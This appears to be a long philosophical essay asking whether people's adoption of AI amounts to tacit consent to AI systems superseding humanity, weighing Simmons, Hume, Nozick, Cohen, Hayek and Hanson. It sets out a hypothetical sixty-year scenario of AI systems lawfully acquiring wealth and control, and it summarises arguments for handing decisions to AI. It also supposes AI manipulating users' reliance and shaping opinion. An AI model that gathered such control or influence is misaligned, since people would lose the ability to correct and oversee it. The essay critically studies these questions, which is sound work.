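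Cíbik explains the power of dissent in a short piece for the Centre for Ethics. After the murder of the investigative journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée in 2018, more than a hundred thousand people protested in Slovakia, and the prime minister, Robert Fico, resigned. The protesters posed no threat of revolution, most of them already supported the opposition, and the government had won a fair election. Cíbik thinks they succeeded because a political society needs its citizens' trust and cooperation as well as laws. When "a substantial part of the population" turns from tacit consent to active dissent, the government loses legitimacy even though its legal position is unchanged. He does not specify how large a "substantial" part is. The Slovak crowds were about 2% of the country's people, though many who stayed at home presumably agreed with them. Hundreds of thousands also protested against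 Andrej Babiš in the Czech Republic, but he was still prime minister when Cíbik wrote.

This definition gives different results for AI than one based on use. A programmer who works with an AI assistant all week but marches against AI companies on Saturday has not tacitly consented, while a retired farmer who has never used a chatbot or complained about one has. With some people protesting and most keeping quiet, the public's consent would be a matter of degree, and it could disappear within months if the protests grew. Private dislike would not be enough to remove it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it worsened, but someone who tells a pollster she is worried and does nothing else has hardly dissented actively.

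The definition is hard to use as an argument that people have consented to being superseded, because people who have never heard of that prospect do not protest against it, and their silence does not show that they agree. A defender would need to add the condition that people know about the prospect, which brings back the dispute about what the warnings taught them.

Cíbik's other work suggests a further limit. *Political Legitimacy of Democratic States* describes free and fair elections as the first step towards democratic legitimacy and the population's acceptance of the system as an equally important second step. In *Democratic legitimacy and social discontent*, Cíbik argues that even elections held under the best possible conditions can fail to produce a legitimate government without minimal public acceptance. People can therefore deprive an elected government of legitimacy by withdrawing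 their acceptance, but it does not follow that acceptance can make up for the lack of an election. AI systems that gained control through procurement and competition would never have won an election.

### Revealed preference

An economist might skip the philosophy and look at what people choose. The theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, infers what people want from their choices instead of their statements. If a shopper buys a bundle of goods x at prices p when another bundle y would have cost no more, so that

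p · y ≤ p · x,

then she has revealed that she prefers x to y. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, as Samuel notes, which suggests that a great many people would rather have it than not.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an AI far more intelligent than today's that offers to relieve people of the fatigue of making decisions, including what to eat, whom to date and how to vote. It argues that, judging by recent trends, people are "all too eager to give up liberty" for convenience and escapism. The paper is a warning and does not treat this eagerness as permission, but a defender of tacit consent could cite such eagerness as evidence that people value convenience more than control.

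A choice reveals a preference only between options that the person had. Suppose two rival insurers each earn $10 million a year. If both automate, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and each earns $8 million after paying for the software. If only one automates, it earns $13 million and its rival earns $4 million. Each insurer does better by automating, whatever the other does, so both automate and both earn less than before. Their choices reveal that each would rather automate than fall behind, but not that either prefers an automated industry to the old one, because neither had that choice. Individuals can be in the same position. Samuel cites a survey in which many young people wished that nobody had invented social media but felt pressure to use it because it exists.

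The defender could answer that voters do choose between whole arrangements, and that they keep electing governments that allow AI to spread. But people who vote for a party are also choosing its policies on taxes, schools and much else, so a vote is weak evidence of what they think about any one policy. Even a reliable record of people's preferences would show at most that they approve, and Simmons distinguishes approval from consent.

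Revealed preference also becomes less informative as people delegate more. *When Autonomy Breaks* points out that consumers without autonomy cannot choose what to buy, and citizens without it cannot vote freely. If an AI assistant does a family's shopping, the purchases may show what the assistant selected instead of what the family wanted, so citing them as proof that the family was content with the assistant would be circular.

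### Gradual release as a public choice

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI defends releasing successively more powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, and put regulation in place. It also lets people "collectively figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low".

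According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company initially held back its language model GPT-2 because it expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, and so treated existing systems with more caution than their apparent power called for. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In *Our principles*, Altman calls this strategy of iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has figured out.

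A defender of tacit consent can argue that people who have lived with AI for several years know more about it than voters would know in a referendum on a technology that did not yet exist. If they have heard the warnings, seen colleagues lose work and still use it, their choice is fairly well informed. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s, which changed ordinary life gradually and unevenly as access spread. Few people would say that the town needed a referendum before homes were wired, although electricity did not make decisions for the town, as AI might.

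OpenAI and Altman do not claim in these texts that people consent to supersession by using AI. OpenAI writes in *AI progress and recommendations* that "society finds ways to co-evolve with the technology", but people also adapt to things they never agreed to, such as a motorway beside their house. When OpenAI discusses choice, it mostly means choice through institutions. Its 2023 text calls for public consultation on major decisions, and its later one expects societies to find democratic ways to decide on trade-offs. On this view, people use AI partly to learn what they want, and the collective decision comes afterwards. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of deploying dangerous technologies unilaterally, without the people's consent, and gradual release does not by itself answer that accusation.

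Two remarks in the 2023 text make it harder to treat gradual release as a public choice. OpenAI did not believe it was "possible or desirable" for society to stop developing AGI forever, so it was not offering people the option to refuse permanently. It also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, even if the transition started slowly. People would then have the least time to object when the stakes were highest, and their experience with weaker systems might be a poor guide to stronger ones.

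Altman has since rejected the outcome users would supposedly be consenting to. In October 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he told POLITICO that society should be ready to tolerate some harms for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but that a serious loss of control was unacceptable. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI. In an essay at the end of November, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that OpenAI would rather do without superintelligence altogether than give up human control over the future to build it. A customer who believes them could reasonably think she is agreeing to a future in which people stay in charge.

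## The case that adopting AI is not consent

Simmons set out a test for when silence counts as consent in an article in 1976, and Simmons kept it in his book three years later. He illustrates it with the chairman who moves a board meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. The members consent by saying nothing because five conditions hold:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
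2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonable and fairly easy to do.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the objector.

The first three conditions exclude people who stay silent because they have misunderstood the situation, and the other two exclude people who understand it but cannot reasonably object. Simmons imagines a chairman who asks objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, and a board whose traditions allow dissent only by a perfect back handspring. But ordinary awkwardness doesn't invalidate consent. A member who keeps quiet because the chairman makes her nervous, or because he might not give her a lift to the station, has still consented.

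Simmons admits that the fifth condition is disputable, since some people would say that a terrified member does consent but that her consent is not binding. The disagreement doesn't matter for his purposes, because she has no obligation either way.

### An office worker and her employer's AI agents

Suppose the claims handler's managers buy AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. The managers email the staff that from next month the agents will assess and pay small claims, and the claims handler will deal with the difficult ones. She reads the email, says nothing and starts working with the agents. She might have consented to the agents, to humanity being superseded, to both or to neither.

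On the first condition, her managers informed her but did not ask her anything, so it is doubtful that she consented even to the agents. Nobody mentioned supersession, so she had no reason to think her silence would mean anything about it.

Some employers consult their staff. If a worker's employer allowed three weeks for comments on its AI agents, she would have a set period and a known way to object to them, as the second condition requires. She can vote or join a march if she is worried about humanity being superseded, but no one has said that doing neither counts as agreeing to it.

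Her managers can easily meet the third condition for the agents by naming the day comments close. The condition may be impossible to meet for gradual supersession, because if control passes to AI systems through thousands of small changes, there may be no day when anyone could say the time for objecting is over.

Whether the last two conditions hold depends on how the claims handler's managers treat objectors. Simmons says both fail if a board member can object only by resigning and forfeiting company benefits. The claims handler is in much the same position if her managers regard working with AI agents as part of the job. A programmer who could find an equally good job within a week might meet the fifth condition even if the claims handler does not, so the same consultation could obtain the programmer's consent but not hers.

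By treating objectors kindly, an employer could therefore get real consent to the agents, but not to supersession, because the first three conditions would still not be met.

An AI user's silence might mean something other than consent. *Representing Silence in Politics* distinguishes people who choose to stay silent from people who say nothing because they believe nobody will listen. Some deliberate silence is a protest. Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, has refused since 1917 to take the seats it wins in the British parliament, and nobody takes this as agreement. Silence after the call for objections at a wedding has a clear meaning because everyone present knows the convention, but no such convention covers people who go on using AI.

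### A procedure that would pass the test

A large population could pass Simmons's test for tacit consent if its government designed a procedure that met all five conditions. Suppose a government proposes to let AI systems make the final decisions on taxes and benefits, with no way for later governments to take the power back. It writes to every adult, explains this in plain language and says that it will treat silence as consent. People have a year to object, by telephone or at any post office, and the letter gives the closing date. Anyone who objects keeps the right to have a human official decide her case, without extra cost or delay. Someone who read and understood the letter and did not reply would have tacitly consented.

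The procedure would be expensive, since the government would have to keep training and paying human officials for the objectors. It also works only where people can be treated separately. One taxpayer can have a human official while her neighbour has an AI system, but they share the same army and world economy. On those matters, an objector could escape the result only by moving elsewhere, and there might be nowhere to go.

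Simmons considers a similar difficulty in Plato's *Crito*. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any man who comes of age and dislikes the city may take his property and leave, so those who stay have agreed to obey. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought that a formal choice between staying and leaving could make staying a sign of consent, because leaving would be a real alternative even if it was unpleasant. Simmons agrees that such a choice could meet the first three conditions. He doubts that it could meet the last two, since people cannot take with them the things they value most, such as home, family and friends. Someone who objected to a worldwide change would be worse off than an unhappy Athenian, who could at least move to another city.

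Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, suggest a safeguard to approximate the conditions for consent in public services that people cannot realistically avoid. For example, citizens would have a period to review and challenge major new rules before an AI system for tax compliance adopted them. This would give people a say, but a taxpayer who challenged a rule and lost would not have consented to it.

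### Acting like someone who would consent

Simmons thinks Locke found consent everywhere because he confused giving a sign of consent with acting in a way that merely "implies" it. A sign of consent is an act that, given the context and the conventions, expresses an intention to consent. Saying "aye" is one, and so is the board members' silence. Other acts imply consent in one of three weaker senses:

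- The act suggests that the person would have consented if someone had asked.
- The act would be pointless or stupid unless the person was ready to consent, as when a man argues at length that only an idiot would refuse to consent to the government.
- The act creates the same obligation that consent would have created, as when someone joins a baseball game and has to accept the umpire's decisions.

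None of these people has consented. A columnist who writes that only a fool would keep human ministers once AI can govern better would look ridiculous if she then voted against the change, but her column gives no AI system the right to govern her. The claims handler has done even less. She likes having AI draft her letters, which is hardly evidence that she would agree to AI systems running the world if asked.

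A defender might do better to appeal to fairness, though that would mean no longer arguing that people consent. People who enjoy cheaper insurance and faster diagnoses because of AI could seem unfair if they rejected the arrangements that made these possible. Simmons thinks that Locke's travellers, who enjoyed the roads and the protection of the law, may have had an obligation of this sort, based on fairness or gratitude instead of consent. Under the principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart formulated and John Rawls developed, people who benefit when others restrict their own freedom by following shared rules should follow those rules in their turn. But customers of an AI company mostly just pay for a service. Even if they owed something to other users, it would be a share of some common burden, and it is difficult to see how that could include giving up control of the world.

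Simmons also distinguishes consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval. The argument from adoption blurs this distinction when its defenders cite the popularity of AI products as proof of consent. But it mainly blurs his first distinction, because it treats using AI as a sign of consent when it is at most evidence of what users would agree to.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse, by treating disapproval as proof that someone has not consented. One traditional objection to the residence theory is that spies, gangsters and revolutionaries also live in a country, and it would be ludicrous to say that they consent to its government. Simmons rejects this objection because an outlaw who hates the government may still have consented to it at some point. Likewise, a poll showing that most people dislike AI does not prove that they never consented to its rule. Critics have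 to show that people never did anything that counts as consenting.

Simmons quotes a joke by Jeremy Bentham about a judge who claimed that English laws had the "virtual consent" of the whole kingdom. In the joke, the ruler of Morocco congratulates his subjects on having only laws to which they have virtually consented, since he makes them all as their virtual representative. *Tacit Consent Without Political Obligation* (2010) makes a more scholarly version of this complaint. It traces tacit consent to the Roman law concept of a tacit declaration of will, which could be a legal fiction, and argues that political theorists had no good reason to think consent could be fictional too. It concludes that basing political obligation on tacit consent is indefensible. Simmons is less severe, since he thinks a small minority of citizens may really have consented.

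### Raz's definition

Joseph Raz defines consent more broadly than Simmons does. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, he counts any behaviour as consent, including a failure to act, if the person believes three things about it:

- It will change someone else's rights or duties.
- It will do so because she acts with that belief.
- Observers will understand it in this way.

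Raz gives the example of a park with a notice at the entrance requiring visitors to obey certain rules. A visitor who has read it consents to the rules by walking in, even if she only wants to enjoy herself. Raz and Puryear both think that an act can give consent even if that isn't its purpose. Raz also thinks that people can consent to someone holding a position, whereas Simmons's definition covers only consent to the actions of others. This helps the defender a little, because if AI systems superseded humanity they would hold a position of power, and there might be no particular action for people to authorise.

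Ordinary users do not consent under Raz's definition either. The claims handler doesn't believe that drafting letters with an AI assistant changes anyone's right to govern her, and she doesn't expect her colleagues to see it that way. In one respect Raz's definition is even less favourable to the defender than Puryear's, because it requires the claims handler to actually have these beliefs, and it is not enough that she should have had them.

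A few people might consent under Raz's definition. A group of engineers could believe that whenever they put an AI agent in charge of something, they give it authority over them, and they could all understand one another's acts that way. They could then consent for themselves, but their belief would not make the claims handler's work consent.

### The man carried aboard asleep

Even people who knew exactly what they were accepting might not be free to refuse it. Hume gave the classic statement of this problem in *Of the Original Contract*, where he was answering the claim that people consent to a ruler by staying in his country. He asks whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages is free to leave. Hume replies that we might as well say that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep freely consents to the captain's authority by staying on board,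 although he would drown if he left.

Most people who use AI chose to start. They are more like a passenger who boards a ferry for a half-hour crossing and learns at sea that it is going to another continent. That she doesn't jump overboard shows nothing about whether she accepts the new destination. The sleeping man is a better comparison for a child born into an economy that AI systems already run.

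Hume also says that a person can tacitly consent only if he "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". People born under an established government generally think they owe it obedience by birth, so he finds it absurd to infer that they have chosen it. By the same reasoning, it is hard to argue both that the rise of AI is inevitable and that the public has consented to it, because the more people believe it is inevitable, the weaker their cooperation is as evidence of consent.

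Hume also did not count willing acceptance after the event as consent. He says that when England changed its king in 1688, a majority of seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million. He has no doubt that most of the ten million accepted the change willingly, but he denies that the decision was left to them. Many people might be just as content with a world run by AI systems and have had just as little choice about it.

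Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent by residence was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler, government and laws. Someone who studied a city run by AI systems and then moved there would be in that position. Residents who were already living there when AI systems came to run it might not be.

### The locked room and the flood

Puryear answers Hume with an example from Locke. A man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see and is delighted to stay. He could not leave if he tried, but Locke says he stays willingly. Simmons similarly concedes that a person can freely choose to spend the evening at home even if someone has secretly blocked the exits. Puryear concludes that people act voluntarily when they do what they want to do, whether or not they could have done anything else.

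Puryear contrasts the man in the room with someone who climbs a tree to escape a flood, an example from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. She climbs only because the alternative is worse, so her choice is not voluntary enough to count as consent. Puryear thinks most residents of liberal democracies are like the man in the room, because they positively like living where they do. He guesses that fewer than one in ten people in the United States would rather leave but cannot, though he cites no survey.

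The insurance company could employ people of both kinds. The claims handler enjoys using her AI assistant and would use it even if her managers did not care whether she did. Her colleague thinks it makes his letters worse, but uses it because he fears losing his job. On Puryear's view, she uses it voluntarily and he does not, although their managers would see the same figures for both.

Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, gives more weight to people's alternatives. He proposes that anyone who rejects every government should be able to acquire a fair share of land and live there under her own laws, so that she would not have to jump into the ocean to leave. But he admits that for many people life alone would be far worse than life in society, however much land they had. He would want such people to have a wide variety of societies to choose from, and enough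 money to move between them and live well, before concluding that they consent by staying. Their staying would then show that the place suited them, rather than "resignation".

Puryear and Otsuka are partly answering different questions. Puryear explains what makes staying voluntary, while Otsuka asks when other people can infer consent from someone's staying. The man in the locked room may be happy to stay, but nobody could tell that from his failure to leave alone. Likewise, if everyone in an industry has to use AI, nobody could tell from a person's use of it alone that they are happy to use it.

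A world adopting AI would pass Otsuka's test only if it still included places that were run by people and prosperous enough to live in comfortably. If competition made those places poor, moving to an AI-run city would be like climbing the tree. Bertram (2003), in *Libertarianism without inequality (5)*, observes that existing states don't meet Otsuka's conditions either, which suggests that none of them has legitimate authority over its citizens. Otsuka replied that actual states do systematically violate people's right not to be ruled without their consent, but that people should not all suddenly stop obeying the law, because the resulting anarchy would be worse. Similarly, if AI systems ran the hospitals and the power grid, people might have good reason to keep them running for the time being without ever having consented to their control.

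*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* describes three ways people lose the option of avoiding automated decisions. A criminal defendant cannot choose a different court if the only one uses software to assess his risk of reoffending. In some sectors, every provider may use such systems. In others, an alternative exists but is impractical, as when a school without algorithmic admissions is too far away. Poor and marginalised people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face systems they have not validly consented to. The paper concludes that consent can at best legitimise low-stakes uses. Puryear could reply that a parent who likes the algorithmic admissions system uses it voluntarily, however far away the other school is. That reply would not apply to the defendant, who probably does not want to be assessed by the software.

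Puryear accepts that if someone had brainwashed the man into wanting to stay in the room, he would not be staying voluntarily. Puryear doesn't think patriotic songs and lessons at school have this effect, since people who grow up with them can still recognise good reasons to leave their country. Ordinary advertising for AI products presumably doesn't either. But an AI system that made its users unable to appreciate reasons for relying on it less would make their continued use involuntary, even if they all said they were happy with it.

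### Wanting the tool and wanting what it leads to

The claims handler may want her AI assistant without wanting AI systems to take control. Puryear would not think this difference decisive, just as he did not in the case of the port in Barbados. He claims that most people willingly remain in their country, not that they willingly accept its government's authority. So her enthusiasm for the assistant may be enough to make her use of it voluntary, but the defender must still satisfy the knowledge condition, which the public warnings about AI meet only in part.

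A similar gap appears when people let companies use their personal data. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that consent traditionally assumes that people agree to something specific that they can foresee and later reverse. Someone may agree to let a company train an AI system on recordings of her voice, but the system can then produce endless new material that she never had in mind. Supersession would be even harder to specify or foresee. The claims handler's software licence can list what the supplier may do with her drafts, but nobody could tell her what AI systems would do once they were in control. Cancelling her subscription would not undo a permanent transfer of power.

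A defender of the tacit consent view could object that people often have to accept results they did not want, as a man who drinks two bottles of wine has to accept his hangover. But knowingly taking a risk does not give anyone else the right to cause the harm. A woman who takes a short cut through a dangerous park knows that someone may rob her, and perhaps she is being foolish, but she has not given the robber permission. Similarly, people who have read every warning about AI and keep using it may share some of the blame if humans lose control, but they have not given anyone the right to bring that about.

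## The case that succession could be legitimate without consent or decision

Even if using AI does not amount to consent to being superseded, supersession might still be legitimate, because power may be rightful without consent. A fair process might be enough, whatever the outcome, or people might come to owe obedience to any power that has lasted long enough and keeps society going. On either view, nobody needs to have decided on the outcome. A few writers now use arguments of this kind to defend a peaceful succession from humans to AI.

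### Just steps

The best-known argument from fair process is Nozick's. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he wrote that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". A just step is one that violates nobody's rights, such as a sale, a gift or a bequest. He asks readers to start with whatever distribution of money they consider fair. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket, a million people come to see him play, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick thinks the new distribution must be fair too. In a sympathetic account, Essential Scholars (2023) explains that the spectators got the game they wanted for their 25 cents, and people who don't care about basketball still have what they had before.

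Nozick also tried to show that a state could be legitimate without the actual consent that Locke required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he subtitled this part of his book "How to Back into a State without Really Trying". He imagines people who have rights but no government and pay private firms to protect them. Clients of weak firms lose their disputes with clients of strong ones and switch, until one firm dominates the territory. That firm forbids the few people who still enforce their own rights from using unreliable methods against its clients. Since this leaves them less able to defend themselves, it owes them compensation, which it provides by protecting them too. The firm now controls the use of force and protects everybody, which makes it a minimal state. Nobody set out to create it, and Nozick argues that it could arise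 without violating anyone's rights.

### Sixty lawful years

AI systems could come to own and decide nearly everything through steps like these. In the first year, an insurance company automates its claims department and pays a claims handler the redundancy money her contract promised. In the tenth, the company's shareholders vote to let an AI system run it, because rivals that have done so make more money. In the twentieth, the legislature allows AI systems to own property and make contracts in their own names, as corporations already do, and the insurer starts paying its AI chief executive in shares. The claims handler dies in the fortieth year after a comfortable retirement. To buy a house, her son sells the shares she left him to a fund owned by an AI system, which made the best offer. A neighbour without children leaves everything to the AI system that looked after him in old age. Towns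 hire AI firms to police the streets and settle disputes, because the firms make fewer mistakes than human officers and judges. By the sixtieth year humans decide very little, though nobody has stolen anything, forged a will or rigged an election.

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) thinks a world dominated by robots could develop gradually, with machines taking over positions that humans used to occupy while cities, professions and firms stayed much as they were.

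Ownership could shift without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose that humans start with 99 units of wealth and AI systems with 1. Humans spend most of their investment income, so their wealth grows by 2% a year, while AI systems reinvest nearly all of theirs and grow by 15%. After t years, the human share of all wealth is

99(1.02)<sup>t</sup> / [99(1.02)<sup>t</sup> + (1.15)<sup>t</sup>].

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
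|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 147 | 16 | 90% |
| 40 | 219 | 268 | 45% |
| 60 | 325 | 4,384 | 7% |

The growth rates are invented, but they show how little people might notice at first. After twenty years humans still own nine tenths of everything, and after sixty they are more than three times as rich as at the start. In a comment on the essay *Alignment and Succession*, a reader makes the general point that gradual disempowerment could happen without violating anyone's property rights.

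If the starting point was just, Nozick's principle implies that the sixtieth year is also just. To prevent that outcome, a government would have to stop the son from selling his shares or the neighbour from choosing his heir. Nozick thought it wrong to impose such losses on individuals for the good of society, because he denied that there is any "social entity" that enjoys the benefit. He would presumably say the same about humanity. The son gains a house, the fund gains some shares, and no separate being called humanity loses by the sale. But people who worry about supersession can say, without believing in such a being, that each person has an interest in having some influence over how the world is run, and that nearly everyone in the story has lost it.

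Nozick's theory also limits what the story can justify. The principle applies only if the process starts from a just situation, and much of today's wealth goes back to conquest, slavery or fraud. Nozick accepted that such injustices call for correction. He also held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. Hanson warns that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve once robots do all the work. If AI owners had bought up the farmland and people could not get food, Nozick would limit the owners' rights. He would not limit them merely because people had lost influence, as long as those people lived at least as well as they would have if nobody had ever owned land.

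Unlike Locke, Nozick thought a free person may sell himself into slavery. But he didn't think anyone may sell their grandchildren, so people born in the sixtieth year would still have all their rights, though they might have little besides those rights.

Owning nearly everything is also different from having a right to govern. The dominant firm in Nozick's account of the state only enforces rights that people already had. An AI firm that became dominant in the same way would have the right to stop burglars and settle disputes, but not to tell people what goals to pursue. This limit might make little practical difference if AI systems also owned the land, the homes and the hospitals, because an owner can decide a great deal without claiming a right to govern.

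### Cohen's objection

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (2009, first published in 1977), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Nozick had overlooked the power that comes with wealth. Someone who pays to watch Chamberlain play basketball probably doesn't consider that he may end up rich enough to have power over her or her children. Cohen therefore proposed a stricter principle, that an outcome is just if everyone involved would still have made the same transactions had they known the results. The claims handler's son might not have sold his shares if he had known that sales like his would leave humans with 7% of the world's wealth. But he might have sold them anyway, because keeping his shares alone would have changed nothing.

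Cohen also denied that third parties keep what they had, because what a person can do with her money depends on how much other people have. Suppose a retired teacher has saved enough for a cottage by the sea. If a hundred millionaires move to the village, she has the same savings but can no longer afford the cottage. In the sixty-year story, everyone who never dealt with an AI system is in her position, and so are people born after the sales.

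In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, Cohen describes workers who have the same natural rights as everyone else but lack the power to use them. A long history of market transactions has left most of them forced to work for somebody. People in the sixtieth year might be even worse off. Cohen's workers could at least go on strike, but a strike doesn't threaten employers who don't need the strikers.

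Another of Cohen's examples suggests that an unjust result can come about without anyone acting unjustly. A rolling pin rolls out of one person's front door, down a hill and into the house of someone who honestly mistakes it for her own. Neither has done anything unjust, but the pin still belongs in the first house. Perhaps control of the world could end up in the wrong hands in the same way. But the owner of the rolling pin never gave it to anyone, whereas the son chose to sell his shares.

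Nozick never answered his critics, but his book contains material for a reply. Hardly anyone foresees the remote effects of what they buy. People who bought the first cars did not know they were helping to empty town centres. If such ignorance made an outcome unjust, people would justly own very little of what they have today. Nor does a person have a right to keep others poor so that her own money goes further. Nozick imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and agree about which partners are most desirable. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two can marry only each other or nobody. Nozick thinks the last two still marry voluntarily, because everyone before them was entitled to choose as they did.

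This is a reasonable answer to the teacher who has lost her cottage. It is less convincing about supersession, because the last couple remain the equals of the other fifty people and can still vote, work and object, whereas people in the sixtieth year might be unable to do any of these effectively. Nozick knew that rich people could try to capture the state for their own benefit. He thought the best protection was a state too small to be worth capturing, together with a reasonably alert citizenry. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose the ability to understand and influence their institutions, so this protection might be missing when people needed it most.

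### Time and habit

In the essay that compares subjects to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, Hume also explains how people come to accept rulers who seized power by force. They obey out of fear at first, but over time they get used to the new ruling family and start to regard it as lawful. They consent because they think the ruler has acquired a title "from long possession", not because they think their consent gave him one. This is close to prescription, or title gained through long use, in Locke's gentler story about fathers who became kings, but Locke made the power a trust that the people could take back.

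Hume thought people have good reason to defer to established power. In his view, people should obey a government, whether or not they ever promised to, because society could not survive without one. Who should govern is often a much harder question, and he gave considerable weight to the claim of whoever was already in power, because revolutions cause disorder. He also thought it unwise to look too closely at how anyone got their position. If people traced the ownership of any house or field far enough back, they would find fraud or injustice.

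By this standard, the AI systems in the sixty-year story would have a stronger claim to rule than most kings, since they never used force. If they ran the courts and the power grid, rebelling against them might also be extremely dangerous, which would be a reason to obey them.

But Hume's argument helps AI systems only once they are in control. Until then, it favours existing human institutions. He writes that each generation should "nearly follow the path" of its parents, and that no individual is entitled to make violent innovations. He allows gradual ones, and calls it fortunate when they tend towards reason, liberty and justice, so he might not have objected to the early years of the story.

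He also gives an example in which sixty years were not enough. The house of Lancaster ruled England for about that long, yet supporters of the rival house of York seemed to grow in number every day. In Hume's own time, some people still supported the royal family that had lost the throne in 1688. He says their critics blamed them for remaining loyal to a family that, in the critics' view, the country had justly expelled, and not merely for holding out so long. If some humans still wanted control back after sixty years, their opponents could not rely on the passage of time alone and would have to show that humanity had deserved to lose it.

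Another difficulty is that Hume treats general opinion as the only standard for settling moral questions, so he could say that if nearly everyone regards AI rule as lawful, there is no higher standard by which to challenge it. This argument is stronger when people form their opinions independently of whoever rules them. If AI systems write most of what people read, the systems may have produced that widespread acceptance themselves. Simmons made the same objection to Weber about governments that indoctrinate their subjects.

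### Institutions that nobody designed

The economist Friedrich Hayek defended unplanned institutions because they often work better than planned ones. Nobody invented language, money or the English common law. They grew as people copied what worked and dropped what did not, and Hayek thought this let them use more knowledge than any planner could. In a 1945 essay he imagines that tin has become scarce. Its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers each cut back by an amount no committee could have worked out for them. They do not need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

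A defender of succession without a decision could say the same about AI. Hospital managers, farmers and insurers each know which of their tasks they can safely hand over. A world assembly voting on whether to accept AI rule would know far less than all of them together, so on this view it may be good that nobody decides.

But Hayek's argument depends on conditions that supersession might remove. He valued markets because they let people use their own knowledge for their own purposes, and this reason no longer applies if human knowledge hardly affects what happens. Trial and error also requires that people can drop what has failed. A town that regrets a new parking scheme can copy its neighbour's, but if the whole world had handed over control, there would be no other society to copy and perhaps no way back. Hayek thought that law which had grown without design could reach a dead end, and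 that legislators might then have to correct it. Someone who follows him would want to keep a legislature that could do so.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questions whether humans have ever controlled their future. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that large states and stricter social hierarchies would follow. The modern world seems to have come about the same way. He thinks no generation really chooses what comes next as long as groups compete. If a change on this scale is illegitimate whenever nobody decided on it, then nearly everything about modern life is illegitimate too.

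Most people would not accept that conclusion, so the lack of a decision is probably not enough to make an outcome illegitimate, but it does not make one legitimate either. Slavery also spread without any general decision in its favour, and nobody now thinks that excuses it. Garfinkel thinks AI could make the world much worse by present people's standards, and he treats that as separate from whether they will be less free to choose their future. He compares hunter-gatherers with the humans in the film *The Matrix*, whom machines keep in a simulated world. Those humans may have no less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers, who could not decide whether farming would spread. But they have far less control over their own lives, since hunter-gatherers could decide such things as where to camp.

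### The next generation

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) points out that future generations eventually take over most decisions, although nobody deliberately chooses to hand them power. He thinks a handoff, in which most important decisions pass from humans to AI systems, could happen as naturally. People might give AI systems political rights, and the systems could eventually become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions, just as a growing group of voters comes to dominate elections.

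Hanson goes further and says that AI systems will literally be humanity's descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that evolution favours creatures that are wary of living rivals but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He says that humans have passed on most of their behaviour through culture instead of DNA for at least ten thousand years. In his view, AI systems inherit that culture, including a liking for art, law and liberty, and will pass it on to the systems they help to build. As Joe Carlsmith explains in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson also expects AI systems to behave roughly like humans because they will have to fit into human jobs and obey human laws.

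This argument depends on a very broad meaning of "descendant". In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson uses the word for anything that a thing causes to resemble itself. He accepts that a novel can be its writer's descendant, and even that a pebble can be the descendant of another pebble that knocked it in the same direction, though not a very valuable one. Readers replied that this definition gives nobody a reason to care about AI systems as they care about their children. It does even less to show that AI systems would have a right to rule, since even loving parents do not owe their children obedience.

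Human generations also differ from a succession to AI because children grow up inside their parents' institutions and eventually fill the same offices. Hume argued that if people were like silkworms, with one generation dying before the next appeared, each new generation could choose its government from scratch, but that because human generations overlap, the young mostly adapt to the constitution they find. In the early years of the sixty-year story, AI systems also adapt to existing institutions, but once they dominate they might have no use for ministries and parliaments built for human beings.

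Children also take over mainly because their parents grow old and die. A young doctor replaces one who has retired, but AI replaced the claims handler in the middle of her career. Nobody could stop one generation from succeeding another, so it makes sense that nobody decides to allow it. But people might be able to prevent or delay a succession to AI.

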